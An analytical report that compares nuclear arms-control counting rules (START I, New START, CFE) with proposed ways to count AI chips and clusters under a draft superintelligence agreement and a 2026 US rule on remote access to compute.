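- The owner had to destroy the platform that held the re-entry vehicles and fit a new one on every downloaded Minuteman III, and on any other missile that lost more than two warheads.
- All land-based missiles of one type at the same base had to have the same number. For submarine missiles, the rule applied to all bases on the same ocean.

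Removing warheads from a platform built for three still leaves three places for them, so destroying the platform made downloading slow to reverse. Each base had a single warhead number, so inspectors never had to work out which silos held missiles with fewer warheads. Another rule stopped a state from downloading an old missile and then building a new one to carry the removed warheads. Once a state had downloaded any land-based types other than the Minuteman III, none of its new land-based types could have more warheads than the lowest number left on any of those downloaded types. A similar rule covered submarine missiles.

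The United States eventually removed more warheads than the treaty's counts reflected. According to the Arms Control Association, each Trident II submarine missile still counted as eight warheads, although most, if not all, carried fewer.

### Bombers

The rules for bombers were much more generous. An American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads but could carry up to 20, and a Soviet one counted as eight but could carry up to 16. Any other nuclear bomber counted as one, even if it could hold 16 or more bombs and short-range missiles.

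The discount for cruise-missile bombers applied to at most 150 American and 180 Soviet aircraft. Each bomber beyond that limit counted as one warhead for each cruise missile it was equipped to carry. If the United States had kept 160 bombers equipped for 20 missiles each, the first 150 would have counted as 1,500 warheads and the last ten as 200.

If one bomber of a type was equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles, the treaty counted every bomber of that type as equipped for them, except those an observer could tell apart. The commentary on the treaty's terms, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, explains that the excepted bombers needed a functional difference that satellites or inspectors could observe. If that difference was not visible from outside, the owner also had to add an external one.

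American officials wanted bomber weapons counted at a discount because bombers are slow and can be recalled, which makes them poor weapons for a surprise attack. The discount also suited the United States because it had more bomber weapons. Even after the discount, bombers accounted for about 22 per cent of the American warhead count and 8 per cent of the Soviet one in the 1990 figures.

### The first stage counts as the missile

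START I counted missiles differently depending on how they were stored. If a missile was kept in separate stages, the first stage counted as the missile. A fully assembled missile counted as one missile. Some missiles were sealed in a canister that also served as a launch tube. The canister counted as holding a missile from the time it left the plant where it was loaded until the missile was launched or removed for elimination.

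START counted the first stage of a missile kept in stages as the missile itself, and upper stages on their own did not count. Without this rule, a government could have kept hundreds of missiles in pieces and claimed that it had none. The first stage was a good choice because it is the largest part and every missile needs exactly one. A missile became subject to the treaty when it first left its production facility, which for missiles kept in stages meant the plant that assembled the first stage. New START kept the same rule, and the American commentary, *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, notes that it applied to every American missile type existing at signature.

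### New types and the SS-25

Because the number of warheads assigned to a missile depended on its type, the parties needed to know when a modified missile became a different type. They had already disagreed about this under SALT II, a 1979 treaty that the United States never ratified but that both sides said they would observe. SALT II allowed each side one new type of light land-based missile. A missile was new if its length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight differed from an existing missile's by more than 5 per cent.

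The Soviet Union used its one permitted new missile type for the SS-24. It then tested the SS-25, a truck-mounted, single-warhead missile, and described it as a modernised version of the 1960s SS-13. American officials said that the SS-25's throw-weight was far more than 5 per cent greater than the SS-13's and called it an illegal second new type. Soviet officials replied that the Americans had underestimated the SS-13's throw-weight. SALT II contained no agreed figure for the older missile, so neither government could prove its case from the treaty. Ronald Reagan cited the SS-25 among other complaints when he stopped observing SALT II's limits in 1986. Data the two sides later exchanged for START I put the throw-weight at about 600 kilograms for the SS-13 and about 1,000 for the SS-25, which favours the American position.

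START I listed the SS-13 and the SS-25 as separate existing types, which ended that argument. For future missiles it required a difference from every previously declared type in at least one of these respects:

- the number of stages;
- solid or liquid propellant in any stage;
- launch weight, by at least 10 per cent;
- length without the front section, by at least 10 per cent;
- length of the first stage, by at least 10 per cent;
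- diameter of the first stage, by at least 5 per cent;
- throw-weight, by an increase of at least 21 per cent together with a change of at least 5 per cent in the length of the first stage.

An increase in throw-weight, the measure at the centre of the SS-25 dispute, was no longer enough on its own to establish a new type of missile. The state also had to change the first stage, which inspectors could measure, and demonstrate the higher throw-weight in flight to a specified range. If a state claimed a new type based on launch weight, the other side could have the missiles weighed.

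START I set higher thresholds than SALT II for a new type of missile, partly because the incentive had reversed. SALT II allowed each state only one new type, so a state wanted its missile to pass as an old one. Under START I a state might want its missile to count as new, because a new type got a new warhead number. If a missile was listed with one warhead, a state could not test it with three unless it qualified as a new type. The negotiators therefore wanted new-type status to require serious engineering and flight testing.

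START I's rules did not remove the incentive to call a modified missile a new type. In 2007 Russia tested the RS-24, which carries several warheads and closely resembles the single-warhead RS-12M2. Some American critics argued that it was the same missile with more warheads, which START I would have forbidden. Russia called it a new type and brought it into service after START I had expired. New START lists the two as separate types.

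### New START counts the load

New START replaced attribution with a count of the re-entry vehicles actually on each deployed missile. Two missiles of the same type could carry different numbers of re-entry vehicles, and a government could change how many each one carried. The parties exchanged updated totals every six months.

Inspections made this possible. Up to ten times a year, inspectors could visit a base that held deployed missiles or bombers. The host first gave them a list of how many warheads each missile there carried. The inspectors then picked one missile, and the host had to let them confirm its warhead count. They could use radiation detectors to check that any other objects on the front section, such as decoys or ballast, were not nuclear.

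Inspectors could check only ten missiles a year, but the other side didn't know which ones they would choose. Suppose a government had secretly put extra warheads on one missile in ten, spread evenly across its bases. If the inspectors used all ten visits on missiles, the chance that they would find no overloaded missiles is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. After three years it would be about 4 per cent. A government that overloaded only a handful of missiles would probably avoid detection, but it would gain very little.

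The treaty still attributed one warhead to each bomber, regardless of its load. Neither side keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers day to day, so inspectors counting the weapons on board would have found none.

### One force under both treaties

The table applies the rules to a single force of 400 Minuteman III missiles, 240 Trident II missiles, 44 B-52 bombers with cruise missiles and 16 B-2 bombers. This is close to the force that the United States planned under New START, and it totals the 700 deployed missiles and bombers that the treaty allowed. The table assumes one warhead on each Minuteman and four on each Trident. The START I column uses the numbers at signature, without downloading. *The "New START" Agreement* (Ford 2010) gives bomber capacities of 20 weapons for a B-52 and 16 for a B-2.

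| Weapon | Number | START I count | New START count | Loaded day to day | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | 400 | 1,200 | 400 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Trident II | 240 | 1,920 | 960 | 960 | 1,920 |
| B-52 | 44 | 440 | 44 | 0 | 880 |
| B-2 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 256 |
| Total | 700 | 3,576 | 1,420 | 1,360 | 4,256 |

The START I count is more than two and a half times the number of warheads loaded on an ordinary day, but fairly close to the number the force could carry. It falls 680 short of that capacity, entirely because of the bombers. The New START count almost exactly matches the number loaded on an ordinary day but leaves out two-thirds of the capacity. If the United States also kept a full load for every bomber at its air bases, the force would have 2,496 warheads quickly available, while the New START count would be 1,420, below the limit of 1,550.

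START I better measured what a country could deploy after a period of preparation, while New START better measured what it had ready to fire. The Congressional Research Service attributes the change in counting rules partly to better relations between the United States and Russia. By 2010 the two governments worried much less about a sudden build-up and wanted more freedom to arrange their own forces.

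### The argument over the bomber rule

Kristensen, a nuclear analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, supported New START but called its bomber rule a "fake" counting rule before the two presidents signed the treaty. He estimated that the United States then had about 2,100 deployed strategic warheads and would count as having 1,650, while Russia had about 2,600 and would count as having 1,740. By his figures, the rule left about 1,310 warheads uncounted. He also asked why, if the negotiators needed an arbitrary number per bomber, they had not chosen ten, as in START I, or twelve, a typical load.

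Ford, a former American official, calculated that the US bomber fleet of the time would count as 60 warheads but could carry 1,136. Adding one warhead for each of the country's 450 land-based and 336 submarine-launched missiles gave 1,922, more than the 1,700 at the lower end of the range allowed by the 2002 Moscow Treaty, which New START replaced. Ford objected to the White House advertising a cut of a third, though he did not think the higher total was dangerous. The Heritage Foundation's *An Independent Assessment of New START* was more hostile, arguing that Russia could legally deploy hundreds of warheads above the ceiling. It noted that START I had at least limited the number of long-range cruise missiles on each bomber.

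Defenders of the rule did not really dispute the arithmetic. The official American commentary describes the rule as a balance between the fact that bombers normally carry no weapons and the fact that they could carry weapons stored at or near their bases. It justifies the low number on the grounds that bombers are slow. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (2010) adds that American governments had sought favourable treatment for bombers for about 40 years, and that the United States gained more from the rule because it had more nuclear bombers than Russia. It also reports that American negotiators had wanted to count the actual weapons at bomber bases, but Russia refused.

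The defence is convincing on safety, since a bomber that takes hours to arrive is a poor first-strike weapon. But it doesn't explain why each bomber counted as one warhead, which was Kristensen's question. The main reason seems to have been that the two sides could agree on that number. Under the Moscow Treaty, the United States counted the weapons stored at its bomber bases, and Kristensen describes how it moved many of them to central storage to lower its total. Counting only the bomber removed that incentive.

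### One number for every chip of a model

An annex to a chip treaty could assign each chip model a fixed total processing performance (TPP). Every H100 would add 15,824 to its owner's total, whatever its clock speed, power limit or job. An idle H100 would count in full, as an empty silo did.

New START's method would be very hard to apply to AI chips. If an inspector counts three warheads on a missile, those warheads will still be there the next day unless a crew opens the missile and removes them. An operator can slow a chip down with a software command before an inspection and speed it up afterwards, or switch it from running a chatbot to training a model in seconds. In this respect a chip is more like a bomber, which can quickly take on a new load from a store that inspectors never see.

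Assigning one fixed number to a chip would overstate the performance of its slower versions. Nvidia sells the H100 as a module for large servers and as an ordinary plug-in card. The card uses the same die with fewer processing blocks active and has a TPP of about 12,100, so counting it as 15,824 would overstate it by nearly a third. Nvidia could ask for a separate number because the two products look quite different. But START I's test for bombers required a functional difference that an inspector could observe. The shape of the board is only an external difference, and an inspector could not see the disabled circuits that make the card slower.

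Governments would also ask for discounts, as the Americans did for bombers. China might want chips like the H20 to count for less, on the grounds that companies use them mostly to run models. Any discount would encourage companies to buy more of the discounted chip, but a quota like START I's could limit this. A treaty could count each country's first 50,000 H20s at their own TPP of 2,368 and every further one at the H100's 15,824, because the two chips share a die.

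### The part that stands for the chip

Chips, like missiles, are shipped in parts. A foundry prints several dozen H100 dies on one silicon wafer and sends it to a packaging plant, which may be in another country. The plant cuts up the wafer and joins the dies to memory. If only finished packages counted, a government could stockpile unpackaged dies without having them counted.

The logic die is the closest equivalent to a missile's first stage. Every AI chip needs one, and very few factories can make them. Memory stacks would be a poor unit to count because their number varies (an H100 has five active stacks and Nvidia's later chips have eight) and because the same stacks fit other companies' products. The die would enter the count when its wafer left the foundry, as a missile became subject to the treaty when its first stage left the plant.

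A missile has one first stage, but a chip package can have one, two or more logic dies, so a counting rule should assign total processing performance (TPP) to each die. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip with two dies, has a TPP of about 36,000, so each die would count as about 18,000. Totals would then be the same whether Nvidia called the B200 one chip or two.

Defective dies pose a problem that the missile negotiators did not have. Some dies on every wafer fail, and the foundry may not know which until someone tests them. A chip treaty could count every die at first and subtract the failures once their owner had destroyed them under agreed procedures.

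START I's canister rule would also be useful. A sealed server built for eight H100s could count as eight chips from the day it left the factory. Inspectors would then not need to open each server, and the owner could ask them to look inside if some slots were empty.

### When a chip becomes a new model

START I's percentages would work badly in a chip treaty, because chips can become much faster without changing size. The A100's die measures 826 square millimetres and the H100's 814, a difference of about 1.5 per cent, but the H100 has more than three times the TPP. Under a rule that required a 10 per cent change in die area, or a 21 per cent gain in speed with a 5 per cent change in area, the H100 would not have been a new model, and every H100 would have counted as an A100, with a TPP of 4,992.

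The manufacturing process would work better as a criterion. Like propellant in the missile rule, it is a difference of kind, and foundries keep records of it. The A100 and the H100 come from different generations of TSMC's process, so the H100 would immediately qualify as a new model. An increase in speed should also be enough by itself, though a decrease should not. If a maker raised a model's TPP by 10 per cent or more, the chip would get a new and higher number. The increase would have to be measured from the figure first declared for the model, not from the previous version. Otherwise a company could add 9 per cent a year and double the speed in just over eight years without the chip ever counting as a new model.

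Moving a chip to a lower number should be harder than moving it to a higher one, because chipmakers have an incentive to seek lower numbers. Under START I, only an increase in throw-weight could qualify a missile as a new type. By the same principle, the H20 would keep the H100's number until Nvidia designed a new die for it.

Nvidia could also disguise a new chip by designing a large die and declaring it to be slow. Borrowing from the 40 per cent rule, the parties could multiply the die's area by the highest performance density achieved on the same process, and count the chip as at least 40 per cent of the result. For an 814-square-millimetre die on the H100's process, the minimum would be 40 per cent of 15,824, or about 6,330 TPP. A chip that Nvidia rated at 2,368 TPP would then count for more than two and a half times its rating.

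### Counting a mixed fleet

The table gives four measures, in H100-equivalents, of a hypothetical company's fleet of 2,000 A100s, 600 H100s and 400 H20s. The first assigns every chip a fixed number based on its die, so an H20 counts as an H100. The second uses the TPP from each product's data sheet. The third compares the chips' speed in FP8, and the fourth compares their memory bandwidth.

| Chips | Fixed number per die | Data-sheet TPP | FP8 speed | Memory bandwidth |
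|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 A100s | 631 | 631 | 315 | 1,194 |
| 600 H100s | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| 400 H20s | 400 | 60 | 60 | 478 |
| Total | 1,631 | 1,291 | 975 | 2,272 |

The A100s count for half as much in the FP8 column because they cannot calculate in FP8, a floating-point format that can represent both very large and very small values. An A100 can multiply 8-bit whole numbers, which gives it the same TPP in 8-bit as in 16-bit work. But a developer who wants to train in FP8, as DeepSeek did with V3, has to use FP16 on an A100, at 312 trillion operations a second. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion in FP8, so it is worth about 6.3 A100s for this kind of training, compared with about 3.2 by TPP. The 3.2 ratio is correct for work that needs FP16.

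An owner could exploit this. If the company sold its 2,000 A100s and bought 631 H100s, its total under the treaty would stay at 1,631, but its FP8 speed would rise by about a third, from 975 to 1,291 H100-equivalents. START I had the same weakness with missiles, since it counted an old warhead and a more accurate modern one as one each.

According to their data sheets, 400 H20s have the same combined TPP as 60 H100s. That comparison is fair for training, but for a chatbot with one user at a time, where memory bandwidth limits speed, the same 400 are worth 478 H100s. A fixed count of 400 therefore overstates their use in training almost sevenfold and slightly understates their use in running models for single users.

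Under a cap of 1,500 H100-equivalents, this company would be over the limit if its chips were counted with the fixed number and under it if they were counted by data-sheet TPP. No single number can be right for every use. START I's negotiators had a similar problem, because warhead numbers did not fully reflect what a large missile could do, so they added a separate limit of 3,600 tonnes on the total throw-weight of each side's deployed missiles. A chip treaty could cap total memory bandwidth alongside total TPP, using the data sheet for both. This company's chips have a combined memory bandwidth of about 7.6 million gigabytes a second. Replacing its A100s with H100s of the same total TPP would reduce that figure, so the company would have to give up some capacity for running models to gain speed in training.

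## Counting groups of chips as one unit

If each chip model has a rating, a treaty can cap a company's whole fleet. It is harder to limit what people may keep outside inspected sites, because many weaker chips can match a few powerful ones. By total processing performance (TPP), 107 H20s or 48 RTX 4090 gaming cards slightly exceed 16 H100s. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement on superintelligence and the American export rule of November 2026 both address this by adding up the chips in a group and limiting the total.

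### The covered chip cluster

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, define a covered chip cluster as any set of AI chips or networked cluster with more speed or more memory than 16 H100s. The limits are 253,184 TPP (16 × 15,824) and 1,280 gigabytes of the chips' own memory (16 × 80), and exceeding either one is enough. Chips form a networked cluster if they meet any of these conditions:

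- they are physically in the same place;
- the links between separate machines add up to more than 25 gigabits a second;
- somebody has networked them to work on tasks together.

Governments would have 120 days from the start of the agreement to bring every such cluster into a declared facility, and would then update their registers at least every 90 days. A large data centre could stay where it is under private ownership, with monitoring. The owner of a smaller group might have to move it into a bigger data centre and use it remotely.

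Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, and they rely on the group's total instead. If an owner could set up a group of chips to train or run AI and its total exceeds the limit, inspectors must be able to monitor it. This makes disputes over whether a gaming card is a look-alike less important, because a single card is far below the limit and a warehouse of them is far above it.

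### Why sixteen

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Nobody can observe how many operations an undeclared group of chips has performed, so the draft limits how fast such a group can work. The authors assume training in FP8 at half of peak speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen H100s then perform:

16 × 1,979 trillion × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second

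At that rate, someone with undeclared chips could reach the monitoring level of 10²² operations in about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. Reaching the banned level of 10²⁴ operations would take a hundred times as long, about two years without a break.

Real training runs are slower. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, and Scher and colleagues estimated that the run used 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Those figures imply that each H800 averaged about 300 trillion operations a second, or 15 per cent of its FP8 peak. At that rate, 16 H100s would take six to seven years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

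The limit works less well against a third threshold in the draft, which bans using more than 10²³ operations to further train an existing model. Under the paper's assumptions, 16 H100s reach that threshold in 73 days. By the paper's count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Ten weeks of extra training on one of those models could produce something more capable than two years of training from scratch, and the hardware could legally go undeclared.

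The paper also gives practical reasons for the limit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many, and nobody would exceed the limit by accident with a few old games consoles. According to the paper, the limit would probably be hard to enforce, and a lower one would be even harder.

### The memory limit

The memory limit is meant to stop developers from training one model across many small groups of chips. In the usual method, each group holds a full copy of the model, trains it for a while, and then exchanges its changes with the others. Training commonly needs about 16 bytes of memory for each weight, to hold the weight, the latest correction to it and running averages of past corrections. A group with 1,280 gigabytes can therefore hold a training copy of a model with about 80 billion weights, compared with the 671 billion in DeepSeek's V3.

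The table shows how many chips of each model it takes to exceed each limit.

| Chip | TPP | Memory (GB) | Chips to exceed the speed limit | Chips to exceed the memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 80 | 17 | 17 |
| A100 (larger version) | 4,992 | 80 | 51 | 17 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 96 | 107 | 14 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 141 | 17 | 10 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 180 | 8 | 8 |
| RTX 4090 | about 5,285 | 24 | 48 | 54 |

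The difference is largest for the H20. Under the speed limit alone, an owner could keep 106 of them undeclared, but the memory limit reduces that to 13. A fixed rating per die, as START I gave each missile type, would allow 16, because each H20 would count as an H100.

Another version of the draft, on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has no memory limit. Under this version, an undeclared group of 106 H20s could hold 10,176 gigabytes, enough for a training copy of about 640 billion weights, nearly the size of V3. The website also rounds the H100 up to 990 trillion operations a second, which raises the speed limit by a negligible 256 TPP. According to a footnote on the site, the limit of 16 is twice the level the book described as clearly safe.

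The memory limit can also cover machines that people wouldn't normally call a cluster. Apple has sold a desktop computer, the Mac Studio, with up to 512 gigabytes of memory shared by its processor and graphics circuits. Three in one office would have 1,536 gigabytes in total. Whether they form a covered cluster depends on whether shared memory counts as "accelerator memory", which the draft's definitions leave open. A treaty could avoid the problem by counting only memory above a certain speed.

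### The ban on splitting clusters

An owner of 24 H100s could escape the limit by putting eight in each of three buildings. Article V of the draft has two provisions against this. Governments may not break up, hide or reassign chips to avoid declaring them or to keep a group from counting as a covered cluster. Groups below the limit may stay outside declared facilities only if nobody combines or networks them into a covered cluster, rotates them among sites to defeat monitoring, or uses them for banned training.

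Whether the first provision applies depends on a group's history. If a hospital with 24 H100s sold eight to a university, both would end up with 16 or fewer, and neither would be hiding anything. A literal reading still seems to forbid the sale, because the hospital's chips would stop being a covered cluster. Someone who bought eight chips for each of three buildings from the start would never have had a cluster to split, so only the second provision would apply, and only once the buyer connected the chips or used them for banned training.

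Both provisions bind governments, which would need domestic laws and sales records to enforce them. The draft calls for governments to make reasonable efforts to track sales, and the accompanying notes suggest monitoring sales above one H100-equivalent. Three RTX 4090s slightly exceed that threshold, but two come to about two-thirds of it, so a buyer could accumulate these gaming cards two at a time without attracting attention.

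### The American limit on rented computing

American rules stopped Chinese companies from buying the best AI chips but not from renting time on them abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that export controls did not cover providers of computing capacity, because they ship nothing to their customers, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that, as a result, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced chips, as data centres there sold computing to Chinese customers.

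The November 2026 rule requires a licence to supply covered chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows that the data centre provides more than 12 million TPP to or for companies based in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. At 15,824 TPP per H100, the threshold equals about 758 H100s, more than 47 times the limit in the superintelligence draft.

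The two limits differ so much because they serve different purposes. The draft is meant to prevent anyone, of any nationality, from training a large model unobserved, so it counts hardware and sets a low limit. The American government wants to stop certain foreign companies from training advanced models on American chips. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the target as data centres that supply "significant volumes of compute" to those companies. The American limit therefore counts the computing that a data centre supplies to them and excludes smaller rentals. A data centre with 100,000 H100s and no such customers would have to be declared under the draft but would not reach the American limit.

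A limit of 758 H100s still allows a lot of training. On the draft's assumptions, that many chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days. At DeepSeek's actual pace, they could repeat the whole V3 run in about five months.

The rule also exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, if the data centre's supplier files a report with the bureau. This is a narrow test based on purpose, and the word "only" is necessary because chips can switch tasks in seconds.

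Lawyers' accounts of the rule leave some doubt about whether computing rented to different companies is added together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the limit as 12 million TPP to "a" company from a restricted country, while Morrison Foerster writes of compute for "companies". If one data centre rented 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese firms, each would receive about 6.3 million TPP and the two together about 12.7 million. The data centre would be under the limit if the firms were counted separately and could be over it if they were counted together. Morrison Foerster calls the threshold and the method of adding up key issues for industry to raise with the bureau, which is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

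A second test covers smaller data centres. The bureau reads an older rule, on chips exported "for" a Chinese entity, as covering any data centre where such a company remotely uses more than half of the total computing. According to Holland & Knight, the bureau says the rule always had this meaning. A data centre with 500 H100s that rented 300 to one Chinese company would be well below 12 million TPP, but the customer's 60 per cent share would bring it under the older rule.

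Neither test solves the problem of weak chips, because the licence requirement applies only to chips and computers in the control list's AI entries. The H20 falls just below the thresholds of its entry. A data centre could reach 12 million TPP with 5,068 H20s, and on the published thresholds none of them would require a licence under this rule. The draft adds up all chips that can do AI work, including those too weak to fall under export controls.

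### Both limits on the same hardware

The table applies the two limits to five examples. It assumes that one Chinese company rents all the hardware in each case, because otherwise the American limit would not apply.

| Hardware | H100-equivalents | Superintelligence draft | Share of the American limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two servers of eight H100s, one building | 16 | exactly at the limit | 2% |
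| Three such servers, one building | 24 | covered | 3% |
| One GB200 NVL72 rack | about 182 | covered | 24% |
| 100 such servers in four linked buildings | 800 | covered | 105% |
| 100 such servers, one in each of 100 unlinked buildings | 800 | not covered | about 1% per building |

The draft doesn't clearly say whether two servers with 16 H100s in total must be declared. Article II covers clusters "greater than" 16 H100-equivalents, while Article V lets groups with "less than" 16 stay undeclared, so a group of exactly 16 falls under neither. The definition in Article II probably prevails, which would exempt the two servers, but one more AI chip in the building, such as a gaming card in an office, would put the group over the limit.

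Whether the draft covers a group of servers also depends on the chip. Two servers of eight H200s have the same TPP as the H100 servers but 2,256 gigabytes of memory, so the draft covers them. A single server of eight B200s exceeds both limits, with about 18 H100-equivalents of speed and 1,440 gigabytes of memory, so the draft covers it even though it doesn't cover two H100 servers.

Scher and colleagues list three H100 servers in one building and the GB200 NVL72 as examples of covered clusters. The NVL72 is a rack of 72 Blackwell packages, each slightly faster than a B200, which Nvidia connects so that they work almost like one processor. Its computing power is more than 11 times the draft's limit, but a Chinese company could rent four of these racks in one data centre without exceeding the American limit. A fifth would exceed it.

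The last two rows describe the same 800 chips. If they are in four buildings of 200 chips each, every building is a covered cluster by itself, and the American limit applies because the buildings are linked. If they are spread over 100 buildings with no links or shared work, neither limit applies, but the chips would be much less useful for training because their owner could only run 100 separate jobs on eight chips each.

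### What makes chips a group

Location is the easiest condition to check, since an inspector inside a building can count its chips. But the draft's condition does not mention ownership. If 48 students in one residence each had an RTX 4090, the building would hold slightly more TPP than 16 H100s, and the draft allows for AI chips to include repurposable hardware. The chemical convention's plant-site rule also adds up the plants on one site, but there a plant operator can file the declaration, and nobody in the residence has that role. A better condition would add up the chips in a building only when one owner controls them or a fast network connects them. Location alone also misses two groups of 16 H100s in neighbouring buildings.

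The bandwidth condition covers neighbouring buildings if a fast cable joins them. The limit is 25 gigabits a second, chosen because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres. An eight-chip H100 server usually has network ports totalling 3,200 gigabits a second, so ordinary data-centre cabling carries more than 100 times the limit. Sending one correction for each of 80 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes about 51 seconds at 25 gigabits a second and less than half a second at 3,200. In conventional training the chips exchange corrections every few seconds, so links below the limit would be far too slow.

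Developers can reduce the bandwidth they need by exchanging updates less often. In 2024, Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents and connected over the internet. The bandwidth condition could miss such a project. It could also cover an ordinary office by mistake, because the draft adds up the bandwidth between separate machines, so thirty computers with one-gigabit connections would count as 30 gigabits per second. A limit per machine or per site would fit the draft's reasoning better.

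The shared-work condition covers the Prime Intellect case regardless of link speed. It is hard to verify, because the only evidence that distant machines are training one model is in software and logs, which are the easiest things to hide. It is also unclear how closely the machines must cooperate. In reinforcement learning, small sites could each generate practice answers from a model and send them to a central site that adjusts the weights. The small sites would never exchange data with one another, but they would all contribute to one training run.

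The American rule's condition for linking sites resembles shared work, but it concerns how the data centres operate. According to Holland & Knight, linked data centres are separate sites whose network makes them "a single pooled resource". Morrison Foerster describes sites that share resources, balance workloads "and" replicate data, while Katten uses "or" instead. Under the "and" wording, two sites that shared every job but did not replicate data would not be linked.

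The condition sets no minimum speed, so a slow digital link may be enough. But a customer can still divide its business among unconnected providers. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of three providers would have 2,100 chips, slightly more than the 2,048 H800s used to train V3, and no provider would reach 12 million TPP. Because of the phrase "to or for", a front company's rentals count as computing for the company behind it. National Law Review notes that the rule covers access through an intermediary. A provider can check who owns its customers, but it cannot see their contracts with other providers.

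### What a lower limit would cost

Inspectors would have to find the clusters that owners don't declare, and small ones leave few traces. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares what outsiders could detect at several sizes. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and usually has large cooling towers or chillers that look out of place on a small building. At 1,000, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. At 100, the whole installation fits in a 12-metre container.

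Power use also becomes less informative for smaller sites. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, roughly what 100 H100s need. Millions of ordinary businesses draw that much power. A program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten also can't rule out that sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could go undetected if the owner tries to hide them.

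Satellites can't find a cluster of even 100 chips, so lowering the limit from 16 to eight, which Scher and colleagues consider possible, would not reduce what they can detect. The authorities would have to rely on sales records, whistleblowers and interviews at either limit. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, and estimate that about a million would remain unaccounted for after a fuller search. A million chips could make up 62,500 undeclared groups of 16 or 125,000 groups of eight. The lower limit would double the number of possible groups, but it would also double the time needed to reach 10²⁴ operations on undeclared chips, from two years to four, and the time needed to reach the limit on further training, from 73 days to about 146.

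Other proposals set higher limits. Koopmanschap and Barten list one that would start regulation at 10¹⁷ operations a second and another at 10¹⁸, or about 100 and 1,000 H100s in FP16. Those limits would be easier to enforce, but 100 undeclared H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about four months.

As algorithms improve, any fixed limit on computation allows more capable AI. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. To hold capability constant, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about 5 after one year, 0.6 after three, and less than a single RTX 4090 after four. They think monitoring at that level would probably be unworkable, and wrong even if it worked, so their agreement also restricts research into better algorithms.

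Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, are less worried. They propose AI chips with a built-in processor that can prove what the chip has been doing, and discuss how to handle chips without one. They think better algorithms also help the owners of large clusters, who will stay ahead and can use their more capable systems to build defences. A treaty would then only need to govern the most advanced models, and the limit on undeclared clusters could move as those models advance. This works if the danger comes from having the best model. If a model of a fixed capability is dangerous regardless of what models others have, as Scher and colleagues think, the limit has to keep falling as algorithms improve.

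The American limit would be easier to lower, because data centre providers already know how many chips each customer rents. At a limit of 6 million TPP, they would have to examine more customers and more chains of ownership, but nobody would have to search for hidden buildings. Customers who conceal who they work for would be the harder cases.

Under the draft, the head of its technical body could lower the cluster limit immediately in an emergency, for 30 days. The United States and China would both have to agree to keep the change after that. If the limit fell from 16 to eight, the owner of 12 H100s would have an undeclared cluster the same day. The draft allows 120 days from the start of the agreement for moving chips into declared facilities, so a later change would need its own grace period.

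## How items leave the count: reassignment, conversion and destruction

A party over its limit can destroy items or alter them until they no longer fit the definition. It may also try cheaper methods, such as moving items outside the treaty's area or handing them to an organisation that claims an exemption. The Soviet Union used both of these cheaper methods around the time it signed the CFE Treaty.

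### The exceptions in Article III

A state could use the seven exceptions in Article III only in line with its normal practice, and most of the exceptions also had their own limit.

| Exempt equipment | Why it was exempt | Possible abuse | Specific limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| In manufacture or factory testing | a half-built tank cannot fight | leaving finished tanks at the factory | none |
| Used only for research and development | armies test new designs | calling ordinary tanks test vehicles | none |
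| Historical collections | museums keep old weapons | keeping a reserve in a museum | quotas and disabling for pieces added to displays after signature |
| Awaiting disposal | scrapping takes time | keeping a reserve in a scrapyard | eight sites; 1 per cent of holdings or 250 items, whichever is greater |
| Awaiting export | states sell weapons abroad | keeping a reserve that has no buyer | at most ten declared military sites, and separate from other weapons there |
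| Armoured combat vehicles and multi-purpose helicopters of internal security forces | border guards and riot police use them | renaming army units as police | only the first 1,000 infantry fighting vehicles |
| In transit across the area | forces and cargo pass through | staying | seven days |

The exceptions for manufacture and research had no numerical limit. States had to report some exempt equipment, but other states could demand an explanation only after an unusually high number had appeared in more than two consecutive annual reports. A state could therefore hold that many for about two years before it had to explain.

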